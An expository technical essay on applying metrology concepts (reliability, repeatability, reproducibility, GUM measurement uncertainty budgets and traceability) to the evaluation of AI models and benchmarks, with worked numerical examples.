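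In psychometrics, reliability is the consistency of test scores. In a standard for certifying people, which IADC Lexicon's *Reliability* reproduces, it is how consistent scores are across different times, places, examiners and versions of the exam. Human examiners are often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers' marks for identical exams differed by dozens of points. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Reliability in this sense is a property of the exam's scores, not of the candidate, so a reliable exam can give a forgetful candidate the same poor mark every time.

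ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Electropedia's 2020 entry for *reliability* in the Internet of Things has the same definition, taken from an information-security standard, so the wording is not specific to AI. The definition gives no period, conditions or number, and "consistent" could mean consistent between runs, from month to month, or across different wordings of the same input.

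Suppose the shop's assistant runs all year without interruption and tells every customer that returns are free, which is false. An engineer who counts only interruptions would call it reliable. A test of its knowledge of the returns policy would give the same score every time. Under ISO/IEC 22989 the assistant is unreliable, because nobody intended it to give that answer.

The committee responsible for the AI standard has started work on measuring reliability, and its early outline mixes these meanings. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024) quotes the definition above, then defines a "reliability level" as failure-free operation for a specified period. It says the assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct or robust, yet one of its examples of a reliability failure is an AI agent that proposes overlapping meetings, which is an incorrect output.

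In another example, a bank's rule engine supposedly had a 10⁻⁸ chance of running for one hour without failure. At a constant failure rate, that would mean a failure about every three minutes, which is hard to believe of a product that had passed extensive testing. The developers then aimed for an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure, or about one failure every six days. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026) had reached the working-draft stage by May 2026.

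### Robustness as a part of reliability

ISO/IEC 22989 treats robustness and reliability as separate topics, but ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. The draft of its second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), keeps it there, next to faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability.

The draft takes its definition of "reliability" from the general software standard, where the term covers specified functions under specified conditions. It counts robustness as one of reliability's five components, but defines it as maintaining correct results "under any circumstances", the same phrase that caused trouble in the draft on neural networks. Robustness therefore covers more conditions than reliability does. A system that works perfectly under its specified conditions and fails under all others meets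 the definition of reliability but lacks robustness. The draft also adopts the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, which gives it a second definition of reliability.

A buyer whose contract requires "reliability according to ISO/IEC 25059" may believe that this includes robustness, while the supplier tests only under the specified conditions. Combining the components of reliability into one score could also hide a serious weakness. If a system scores 99% on four components and 60% on the fifth, robustness, the average is still 91%.

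The simplest remedy is to add the unusual conditions to the specified ones. If the shop specifies that customers will dictate messages and make spelling mistakes, handling those messages is part of reliability under either reading. The buyer should still ask for a separate robustness figure.

### Naming what stays fixed

When metrologists describe how well repeated measurements agree, they specify which conditions stay the same. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, its companion entry on reproducibility, and AgroParisTech's university teaching page *Repeatability/Reproducibility* together give three sets of conditions. The last column applies them to a language model.

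| Conditions | What stays the same | What changes | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place | Only the run, within a short time | The tester sends the same prompt again with the same settings |
| Intermediate precision | Procedure and place | The date, and possibly the operators, calibrations or equipment | The same laboratory repeats the test on another day, with a new random seed or on another server |
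| Reproducibility | The object, or a similar one | Place, operators and measuring systems, and possibly the procedure | Another laboratory tests the same model with its own test software |

(A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices.) *Repeatability* is the precision of results under repeatability conditions, usually expressed as a standard deviation, and the other two terms are defined the same way.

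JCGM says in a note that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. For a language model, the tester has to say whether that set includes a fixed seed. With a fixed seed, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, but users normally don't fix the seed and will see much more variation.

Settings meant to remove all randomness don't always do so. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, cites work by Atil and colleagues showing that the remaining variation can change how models rank. Rounding is one cause. A computer adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can get a slightly different total if it adds them in a different order, and on a shared server the order may depend on how many other requests are waiting. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks,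 and the rest of the answer may then differ.

A new version of a model is a different object, so a change in score between versions is not a lack of precision. The 2024 outline on reliability describes a company that buys access to a language model and automatically gets the latest version. When an update changes the format of the answers, the company's own system stops working. A tester who repeats a test after a month without recording the version can't tell whether the model changed or the scores just vary from run to run.

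When an inspector weighs the same metal weight ten times, the variation in the readings comes from the scale. If a tester runs a language model ten times, some of the variation in scores comes from the model giving different answers, and some may come from the grader. To separate the two sources, the tester can save one set of answers and have the grader mark it several times.

### Two programs that are right 90% of the time

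As with the two programs that read scans, the same accuracy can come from random failures or from fixed ones. Suppose an erratic program has a 10% chance of failing on each try at any question, while another always fails on the same 10% of questions. The table shows how often each program gets a question right several times in a row.

| Tries in a row | Erratic program | Program with fixed failures |
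|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Running the test twice would tell the two programs apart. The erratic program's results change on about 18% of the questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while the other program's results don't change.

Which program is better depends on the use. Someone who can recognise a wrong answer may prefer the erratic one, because a second try will probably work. A company that needs the same routine job done correctly every night would prefer the program with fixed failures, provided it doesn't fail on that job. The company's engineers can also look for the questions the program gets wrong and send those to a person.

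### Humanity's First Exam

Real models fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or the picture layout.

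Each model tried every question six times. To score consistency, the team calculated the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. One failure is expensive under this rule. If five tries are correct, only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four avoid the failed one, so the question scores 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 tries, four at each question, are all correct. The results for the five best models were:

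| What has to be correct | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 96.9% | 95.6–97.8% |
| Four tries at the same question | 95.5% | 93.8–97.5% |
| Four tries at each question in a family | 85.8% | 80.5–92.4% |

Repeating a question lowers these models' scores by little more than one percentage point, so most of their failures are on questions they fail every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed four tries in a row on 97.5% of questions, compared with the 91.5% expected if its failures had been random. Weaker models were more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time.

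The score drops from 95.5% to 85.8% because models must answer four different questions correctly, and it matters little that the questions are related. Four unrelated questions would give about 83% (0.955⁴). Kelly and colleagues found that when a model failed one question, it was only slightly more likely to fail others in the same family. The 85.8% therefore depends heavily on the decision to require 16 correct tries. With eight questions per family, the same models would probably score near 70%.

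The family score also combines two properties that a metrologist would keep separate. Asking the same question four times tests repeatability, while changing the names or the picture tests robustness because it changes the input. A buyer should ask for a separate figure for each.

The scores also depend on reasoning effort and on how refusals are counted. With less reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try score fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, and its family score fell further, from 80.5% to 63.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

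These figures don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because the team didn't test people repeatedly. Four people tried each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers to the questions the team kept were correct. Someone with a random 9.2% chance of error on each try would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time.

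### How much scores change between runs

On longer tasks, the variation can be much larger. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which a model uses software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. That standard deviation is close to the 4.7 points expected if each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success.

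Some of that variation comes from the grader, a language model that writes new marking criteria for each task on every run. Two runs could therefore judge the same task by different criteria. A company that runs this benchmark once before an update and once after should expect the two scores to differ by several points even if the update did nothing. (The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 5.4, or 7.6 points.)

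A grading model can also give different scores to the same answers. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers had the grading model mark 200 cases per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

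Scores can hide disagreement about individual decisions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed each sample of simulated data three times, giving a yes-or-no conclusion each time. On 20 samples with no effect, the leading models Opus, Sol and Terra gave three matching conclusions for 80%, 85% and 70% of samples respectively. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, did so for 45%, and for only 15% when the data contained a weak effect. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. With 20 samples, the difference between 15% and 25% may well be chance, but an agent at that level is not giving repeatable conclusions.

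Code tests seem more stable. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports *intraclass correlations* between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a coding benchmark. Here, the correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from lasting differences between questions. It would be 0 for the erratic program above and 1 for the program with fixed failures. Running the same questions more times can reduce only the remaining share, which at 0.95 is a twentieth of the variance, so the tester needs new questions to reduce the rest.

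### What another laboratory would find

A company can measure its own repeatability in an afternoon, but measuring reproducibility takes several laboratories. These laboratories may word the instructions differently, extract the answers with different software, or grade them with a different model.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data to show why good agreement between runs is not enough. In the simulation, language models rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. For each of 12 combinations of prompt and model, five runs agreed closely, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Real differences between the learners' responses accounted for 67.5% of the total variance, run-to-run variation for only 6.7%, and the choice of prompt and model for the remaining 26% or so. A laboratory that only reran its own set-up would miss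 the variation due to prompt and model, which would show up when a second laboratory used another prompt and another grader.

ISO 5725 has a simple model for this. Each result is the sum of a general mean, a shift that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error that differs from run to run. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out how the variances combine:

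> reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose four laboratories each run the same test on one model five times. Their average scores are 80%, 84%, 86% and 90%, and the runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance of the four averages is 17.3. Run-to-run variation accounts for 0.8 of this (its variance of 4, divided by five runs), so the between-laboratory variance is 16.5. Adding the run-to-run variance of 4 gives 20.5, which makes the reproducibility standard deviation 4.5 points. A company that tested in only one of these laboratories would have reported 2 points. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, already includes this calculation.

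Even "reproducibility" needs a definition next to it. In Gauge R&R, a common method for checking industrial measuring equipment, the word refers to the variation between laboratories alone, which here has a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

An estimate of the between-laboratory standard deviation from only four laboratories could also easily be wrong by 40%. It will be too low if the laboratories all download the same test software and use the same grading model, because little besides their location will then differ. JCGM therefore includes different measuring systems as well as different places in its definition of reproducibility conditions, and adds that a specification should list what changed and what didn't, as far as practical.

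## Stating the uncertainty

A company that tests a model in one laboratory usually publishes one number. If four competent laboratories could have reported anything from 80% to 90%, readers need a statement of measurement uncertainty, which describes how far the published number may be from the quantity the tester meant to measure. Since 1993, the GUM has explained how to calculate this uncertainty. Its method is not especially controversial, but metrologists have been arguing since 2021 about what the word "uncertainty" means.

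### A parameter or a doubt

The GUM recognises two meanings of "uncertainty". In the broad sense, it means doubt about whether a result is valid. It can also mean a number that expresses this doubt, such as a standard deviation. The GUM's formal definition uses the second meaning, in which uncertainty is a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. VIM3 defines it in nearly the same way, so under that definition the measurement uncertainty of the parcel's mass is the 3 g itself.

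In 2023 Working Group 1 switched to the first meaning. GUM-1, its new introduction to the GUM (also published as OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, 2023), defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about "the true value of the measurand" after measurement. The 3 g is then one way to express that doubt, and an interval or a full probability distribution would be another.

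This wording is older than GUM-1. Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces it to a guide he wrote for NIST in 2015, which drew on a beginner's guide that Stephanie Bell of NPL published in 1999. JCGM's proposed version for VIM4 omits "true", with a note that the word is redundant.

In the slides *Measurement uncertainty*, Walter Bich (2025), who leads Working Group 1, argues for the change. He says the current definition is so close to that of standard uncertainty that people confuse the general idea with one particular number. He also says it is too narrow for many modern measurements, including those that use AI. Suppose a tester measures a model's accuracy and its refusal rate in the same test. The errors in the two results may be related, so the tester needs a covariance matrix (a table of how the results vary together) rather than a single parameter. "Doubt" covers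 this case, and Bich adds that it extends easily to the labels that AI classifiers produce.

Bich accepts that doubt is a subjective state of mind. He would describe it with a probability distribution and summarise the distribution with the standard uncertainties and intervals that laboratories already use. He therefore expects "no impact whatsoever on current laboratory practice".

Six members of Working Group 2 published their disagreement that December. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) first object that the new definition turns a mathematical entity into a psychological one. They ask whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts for a psychologist to analyse. They agree that many uncertainty figures involve personal judgement, since the GUM itself bases some of them on degrees of belief, but they think this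 concerns how people evaluate uncertainty, not what uncertainty is.

Their second objection is about true values. A laboratory knows the value it reports, because it chooses that value, but it generally cannot know the true one. The GUM's wording refers only to values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, which people can accept whether or not they believe in true values. Omitting the word "true" from the VIM4 proposal doesn't meet this objection, because the word is redundant there and removing it leaves the meaning unchanged.

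They also object to "the" in "the value", because it implies that the measurand has only one value. Most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty, so more than one value fits the description.

Bich anticipates some of this in his slides. He concedes that it is controversial to assume a quantity has a single true value, but points out that estimation theory, the basis of most data analysis, makes that assumption. He adds that people can know the true value exactly in several cases. When only a distribution can represent a phenomenon, the existing advice in the GUM is to treat the quantities that describe the distribution as the measurands.

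The objection about psychology seems the weakest of the three. Both sides quote the GUM's sentence that uncertainty means doubt, and an uncertainty budget would list standard deviations under either definition. They also agree that "parameter" is too narrow. Mari and colleagues would replace it with "mathematical entity", which would include Bich's covariance matrices and probability distributions. The two sides still disagree about true values, which also divided people over the definition of accuracy.

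### The webinar and the draft

JCGM presented the proposed definition at a public webinar on 2 July 2025. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* reported more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn. It also announced that the next draft of VIM4 would contain the new definition, but that draft did not include it.

According to JCGM's minutes of the January 2026 meeting, about 450 people answered two poll questions. Two-thirds were in favour of putting the new definition in VIM4, and half said they needed more justification before they could form an opinion. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six supported including the definition while also saying they could not yet form an opinion. The minutes suggest that the questions may have confused some people. The poll is weak evidence for either side, and the chair had told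 the audience that it was only a snapshot of current views.

Before the webinar, JCGM had described the definition as the agreed position of both working groups. By January the groups had agreed on ten other entries about uncertainty but not on this one. Some members of Working Group 2 thought the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, which led to the paper by Mari and colleagues. Work on the further justification went slowly, so the group kept the VIM3 definition in the draft that went to the vote rather than delay the whole vocabulary.

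### What each side would change in an AI test report

Suppose the furniture shop's tester finds that rewording lowers the assistant's performance by 5.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the values one could reasonably attribute to the drop. Under the draft's definition, the tester can write "measurement uncertainty: 1.6 points". Someone who follows GUM-1 would write "standard uncertainty: 1.6 points", because the 1.6 only expresses the uncertainty. Both sides accept the second wording, so a tester might as well use it.

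The dispute over single values can affect the uncertainty figure. D, the drop in the shop's test, depends slightly on which team of writers rewords the requests. Suppose different teams, all following the instructions, would get drops with a standard deviation of 1 point. Someone who insists that D has one value could define it as the average over all suitable teams. If the tester divides the work among four teams, the uncertainty from this source falls to 0.5 points (1/√4).

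Someone who accepts a range of values could leave D as it is and count every team's drop as a legitimate value. Hiring four teams would then give a better estimate of the range without narrowing it, so the figure would stay at about 1 point. The average is more useful for comparing two assistants that the same teams have tested, while the range is better for predicting what another laboratory will find. A report should state which of the two its uncertainty refers to, because the tester cannot determine this from the VIM's definition of uncertainty.

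The objection that true values are unknowable is weaker for some AI tests than for steel rods. If a program always gives the same answers and is tested on 1,000 sums, anyone can run it and count the correct answers, and that count is the true value for those 1,000 sums. The shop can't do this for D, which covers a much larger set of requests and relies on people's judgement of each reply.

### How the GUM's calculation works

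The calculation starts with a *measurement model*, which the GUM writes as Y = f(X₁, …, X_N). Y is the measurand, and the Xs are the *input quantities*, meaning everything that affects the result enough to matter, including corrections. For the parcel, the model is the reading minus the scale's bias, which gives 2.043 kg − 0.008 kg = 2.035 kg.

Each input needs an estimate and a standard uncertainty, and the GUM gives two ways to find the standard uncertainty. The first, a *Type A evaluation*, is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. If the clerk weighs the parcel ten times and the readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 g, then the standard uncertainty is 2.5 g for a single reading and 2.5/√10, or about 0.8 g, for the average.

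A *Type B evaluation* uses any other information, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or past experience. The inspector's report might give the scale's bias as 8 g ± 3.2 g and state that the 3.2 g is two standard uncertainties. The clerk then halves it to get a standard uncertainty of 1.6 g. Sometimes the only information is that an error lies between two limits, −a and +a. If all values between them are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3.

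Type A and Type B evaluations differ only in the evidence behind them, though people often assume that Type A is for random errors and Type B for systematic ones. The inspector may have found the 1.6 g by weighing a certified weight many times, which is a Type A evaluation. For the clerk, who takes the figure from the report, it is a Type B evaluation.

The *law of propagation of uncertainty* combines the inputs:

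> u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum is over all the inputs and the second over every pair of them. Each c is a *sensitivity coefficient*, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit (the partial derivative of f). u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of two inputs. It is positive if their errors tend to go in the same direction, negative if in opposite directions, and zero if the errors are unrelated. For the parcel, the coefficients are 1 and −1 and the errors are unrelated, so the standard uncertainty is √(2.5² + 1.6²), or 3.0 g.

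Many reports give an *expanded uncertainty*, U = ku, where u is the standard uncertainty and k is the *coverage factor*. If the possible values follow a bell curve, an interval of ±2u contains about 95% of them, so k is usually 2. A reader needs to know k, because "± 6 g" could be two standard uncertainties of 3 g or three of 2 g.

The meaning of "y ± u" also depends on the shape of the distribution, as Possolo and Bodnar point out in *Redefining Standard Measurement Uncertainty*. The interval covers about 68% of a bell curve but only about 58% of a distribution in which all values between two limits are equally likely.

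The propagation formula approximates the model by a straight line near the estimates. This is exact for a subtraction, but it can be badly wrong for a ratio. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise in 4 of 1,000 requests as customers wrote them and in 8 of a different 1,000 after rewording. False promises are twice as common after rewording, and the formula gives this ratio of 2 a standard uncertainty of 1.2. The interval for k = 2 therefore runs from −0.4 to 4.4, although the ratio can never be negative.

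For such cases, JCGM published a supplement in 2008 on the *Monte Carlo method*. The tester gives each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this perhaps a million times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the false promises, it runs from about 0.6 to 7. The interval extends much further above 2 than below it because the denominator, the rate for the original requests, could easily be well below 4 in 1,000.

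GUM-1 also recommends Monte Carlo as a check on the formula. If the two methods agree closely enough for the purpose, OIML accepts the formula's answer. The formula itself needs some correction for nonlinear models. JCGM's minutes record a "significant inconsistency" in how the GUM handles them, and Working Group 1 has circulated an amendment. Part 5 of the GUM, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), published in July, has 137 pages of worked examples.

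### A budget for the shop's assistant

An uncertainty budget lists each source of uncertainty, its size and how the sources combine. Suppose the shop's tester draws 1,000 requests at random, and the assistant handles 920 correctly as customers wrote them and 870 after rewording. Of the 1,000 requests, 70 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so the measured value of D is 5.0 points. (All the figures here are invented.)

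The measurement model could be:

> D = S + J + W

S is the drop in the sample. J corrects for mistakes the judges make consistently, and W corrects for the way this particular team rewords requests. The tester has no reason to think either correction is more likely to be positive than negative, so the best estimate of each is zero. Both still belong in the model because the true value of each is unlikely to be exactly zero.

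**Sampling.** Each request scores 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is 0.05. The average of the squares is 0.09, because 90 of the 1,000 requests changed. The variance is therefore 0.09 − 0.05², or 0.0875. This Type A evaluation gives the average a standard uncertainty of √(0.0875/1,000), which is 0.0094, or 0.94 points.

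The assistant answered each version of a request once, so some of the 90 changes happened only because its replies vary from run to run. The 0.94 points therefore include that randomness, and a separate entry for it would count it twice. The same is true of slips by the judges, as long as they occur at random.

The GUM's formula gives the same figure when its covariance term is included. The share correct as written has a standard uncertainty of 0.86 points, and the share correct after rewording 1.06 points. If the two were unrelated, the drop would have a standard uncertainty of √(0.86² + 1.06²), or 1.37 points. But both shares come from the same requests, so a sample with many hard requests lowers both, and part of the error cancels in the subtraction. Including the covariance reduces the standard uncertainty to 0.94 points. A tester who used separate requests for the two halves of the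 test would need about twice as many to reach the same uncertainty.

**Judging.** The judges may also share a misunderstanding, for example about when the shop refunds delivery costs. The resulting errors usually affect both versions of a request equally and cancel out, but they don't if rewording makes the assistant mention delivery costs more often. In earlier tests, a specialist in the shop's rules rechecked the judgments, which changed the drop by up to 1.4 points in either direction. Treating ±1.4 points as the limits of the error gives a standard uncertainty of 1.4/√3, or 0.8 points.

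**Rewording.** In earlier, much larger tests, different teams followed the same instructions, and about 95% of their drops were within 2 points of the average. If the drops follow a bell curve, the standard uncertainty is 1.0 point.

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests, and randomness in the replies | A | 0.94 | 35% |
| Consistent mistakes in judging | B | 0.8 | 25% |
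| The team's way of rewording | B | 1.0 | 40% |
| Combined | | 1.6 | 100% |

The combined uncertainty is √(0.94² + 0.8² + 1.0²), which is 1.6 points, and the expanded uncertainty for k = 2 is 3.2 points. The tester can report the drop as 5.0 ± 3.2 percentage points, k = 2, with about 95% coverage. The drop is probably between 1.8 and 8.2 points.

This calculation assumes that the three sources are unrelated. If a team's odd phrasing also misleads the judges, the errors in J and W might have a correlation of 0.5, which would raise U to 3.6 points. OIML warns against ignoring such dependencies without justification.

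The budget also tells the shop where more work would help:

| Change to the test | Expanded uncertainty, k = 2 (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| 4,000 requests instead of 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 requests | 2.6 |
| Half the uncertainty from judging | 2.9 |
| Half the uncertainty from rewording | 2.7 |
| Half of both | 2.3 |

Halving the uncertainty from rewording reduces the overall uncertainty about as much as testing four times as many requests. According to ISO/IEC's list of entries, the draft of VIM4 keeps the term *target measurement uncertainty*, an upper limit that people set in advance based on what they need the result for. Testing about 1,450 requests will meet the shop's target if it is 3 points for U, but no number of requests will meet a target of 2.5 points until someone improves the judging or the rewording.

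### Error bars in AI evaluation

AI researchers increasingly publish error bars with their test scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics, using a comparison of two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on tests of mathematics and coding. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions someone might have asked, as in the sampling entry for D.

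Calculating the standard uncertainty requires checking whether the questions are independent. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which tests school mathematics in several languages. Suppose a test has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model gets 80% of the 2,500 questions right. If the questions were all independent, the standard uncertainty would be 0.8 percentage points. But if the model solves each problem either in every language or in none, the test contains only 250 independent results, and the standard uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points.

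The error bar on a score also depends on whether the score describes only the questions in the test or a wider set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total noise into *prediction noise*, which comes from randomness in a model's answers, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. The erratic program and the one with fixed failures are both right 90% of the time, so a single run of either on 1,000 questions has a standard uncertainty of 0.95 points. For the erratic program this is all prediction noise, and averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.3 points. The program with fixed failures has only data noise, so its uncertainty stays at 0.95 points however many runs are averaged.

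NIST makes a matching distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, performance on the broader population of similar questions. For the program with fixed failures, one run establishes benchmark accuracy exactly, so a company could honestly report it without an error bar. The program's generalized accuracy still has an uncertainty of 0.95 points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate both quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* using *generalized linear mixed models*, a family of regressions that can estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variance comes from each source.

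Testers can compare two models by asking both the same questions and analysing the differences on each one, as the shop's tester did with the two versions of each request. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, this can reveal differences several times smaller than they could otherwise detect, especially when prediction noise is larger than data noise.

To measure how much agents' scores vary between runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) collected 60,000 attempts at the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, from three models in two software set-ups. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation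 of at least 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

All of this work concerns the first entry in the shop's budget. An ordinary 95% error bar on D would be ± 1.8 points, while the full budget gives ± 3.2, so the ordinary bar omits about two-thirds of the variance. It is correct only for how much D would vary if the tester drew another 1,000 requests with the same writers and the same misunderstandings among the judges.

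Published scores have similar gaps, one of which concerns the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, summarised in ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), tested Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the largest and smallest allocations, which is more than the usual difference between the top models on a leaderboard. Allocations of up to three times the benchmark's specification mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, the extra resources let agents solve problems they could not solve before.

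A crash caused by the test environment is an error, and the tester should prevent it or correct for it. An agent that solves more problems because it has more memory really does perform better, so the tester should include the amount of memory in the description of the measurand. If a report does not mention the hardware, a reader who knows only that the score could lie anywhere in a 6-point range can add a Type B entry of 6/√12, or 1.7 points.

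Missing tasks also add uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. With no other information, this 4.6-point range gives a Type B entry of 1.3 points.

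A score of 70% on a coding test of 477 problems has a sampling uncertainty of 2.1 points. If the test had both of these gaps, the combined standard uncertainty would be √(2.1² + 1.7² + 1.3²), or 3.0 points. The interval for k = 2 would be ± 6 points instead of ± 4.2.

Faulty tasks can do more damage than either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. If each broken task rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 70%. As with wrong labels, testing more tasks of the same quality would not help. The tester should remove the broken tasks because they make the score wrong in a known direction. An uncertainty is meant to cover only what remains after correcting known errors.

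The list should also include the choice of prompt and grader, since either can change a score even when repeated runs agree closely. OIML advises against omitting any source that contributes meaningfully, because omitting one can make results from different laboratories look incompatible or lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets its specification. It also accepts that the effort should suit the purpose, and for many tests a spreadsheet is enough.

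### Whether the Type B figures are guesses

The judging and rewording entries for D rest on a few earlier tests and someone's opinion that those tests are relevant. A statistician might therefore prefer to publish only the 0.94 points, which anyone can recalculate from the data, because combining that figure with the other two would make the result depend partly on guesses.

But leaving an entry out has the same effect on the result as entering zero, and zero is a worse guess than 0.8 or 1.0. We should expect the choice of writers to make some difference, since two people will reword the same complaint differently. The GUM notes that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, especially when the Type A evaluation rests on few observations. A standard deviation from four laboratories is a Type A figure, and it could easily be wrong by 40%.

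A budget also lets critics replace figures they don't believe and recalculate U, which they couldn't do if the tester reported only the sampling error. If an auditor thinks the uncertainty from rewording should be 2 points instead of 1, U rises from 3.2 to 4.7 points. The measured drop of 5.0 points is still larger than that, so the auditor and the tester can agree that rewording probably makes the assistant worse, though they will disagree about how much worse it could be.

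Measuring the effect directly would be better still, but it is expensive. If four teams each reworded 250 requests, the drop each team measured would have a sampling uncertainty of 1.9 points, which would hide a typical difference of 1 point between teams. Each team would need several thousand requests, though fewer if all the teams reworded the same ones. A small supplier may only be able to afford a reasoned Type B figure.

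The objection is stronger for AI than for weighing parcels. The clerk's Type B figure comes from an inspector who measured something, has no stake in the parcel and follows a common procedure. A supplier testing its own assistant has an obvious reason to choose small figures and seldom has anything like an inspector's report to take them from. The tester should therefore state the evidence and the assumed distribution for each Type B entry, so that someone else can dispute both.

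People can also check Type B figures against later results. If a supplier has published 20 intervals with a stated coverage of 95%, and much larger tests later measure the same quantities, about 19 of the new values should fall inside the intervals. If only 12 do, the supplier's uncertainty figures were too small, and an auditor has good reason to increase the next ones.

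## Building a chain of traceability

Much of an uncertainty budget comes from other people's work. The post-office clerk took the uncertainty of the scale's bias from an inspector's report, and the inspector relied on the certificate for a metal weight. A mistake in either document would make the clerk's budget wrong. Metrologists guard against this with *metrological traceability*, which links a result to an accepted reference through comparisons that other people can check.

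### A property of the result

CEOS's *Traceability*, a glossary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, reproduces the VIM3 definition. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the measurement uncertainty. For the parcel, the chain might look like this (the figures for the three weights are illustrative):

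| Link | Compared with | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory's standard | The definition of the kilogram | 0.02 mg |
| Calibration laboratory's 2 kg weight | The national standard | 1 mg |
| Inspector's 2 kg weight | The calibration laboratory's weight | 30 mg |
| Scale's bias near 2 kg | The inspector's weight | 1.6 g |
| Parcel | The scale | 3.0 g |

Uncertainty grows at every link, but nearly all of the parcel's 3 g comes from the last two. The clerk can ignore the rest.

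Traceability belongs to the result of 2.035 kg, not to the scale or the post office. If the clerk forgets to subtract the 8 g, or weighs a 20 kg trunk on a scale that the inspector checked only near 2 kg, the result isn't traceable, even though the scale has its certificate. JCGM notes in its 2023 draft of VIM4 that even a traceable result may be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

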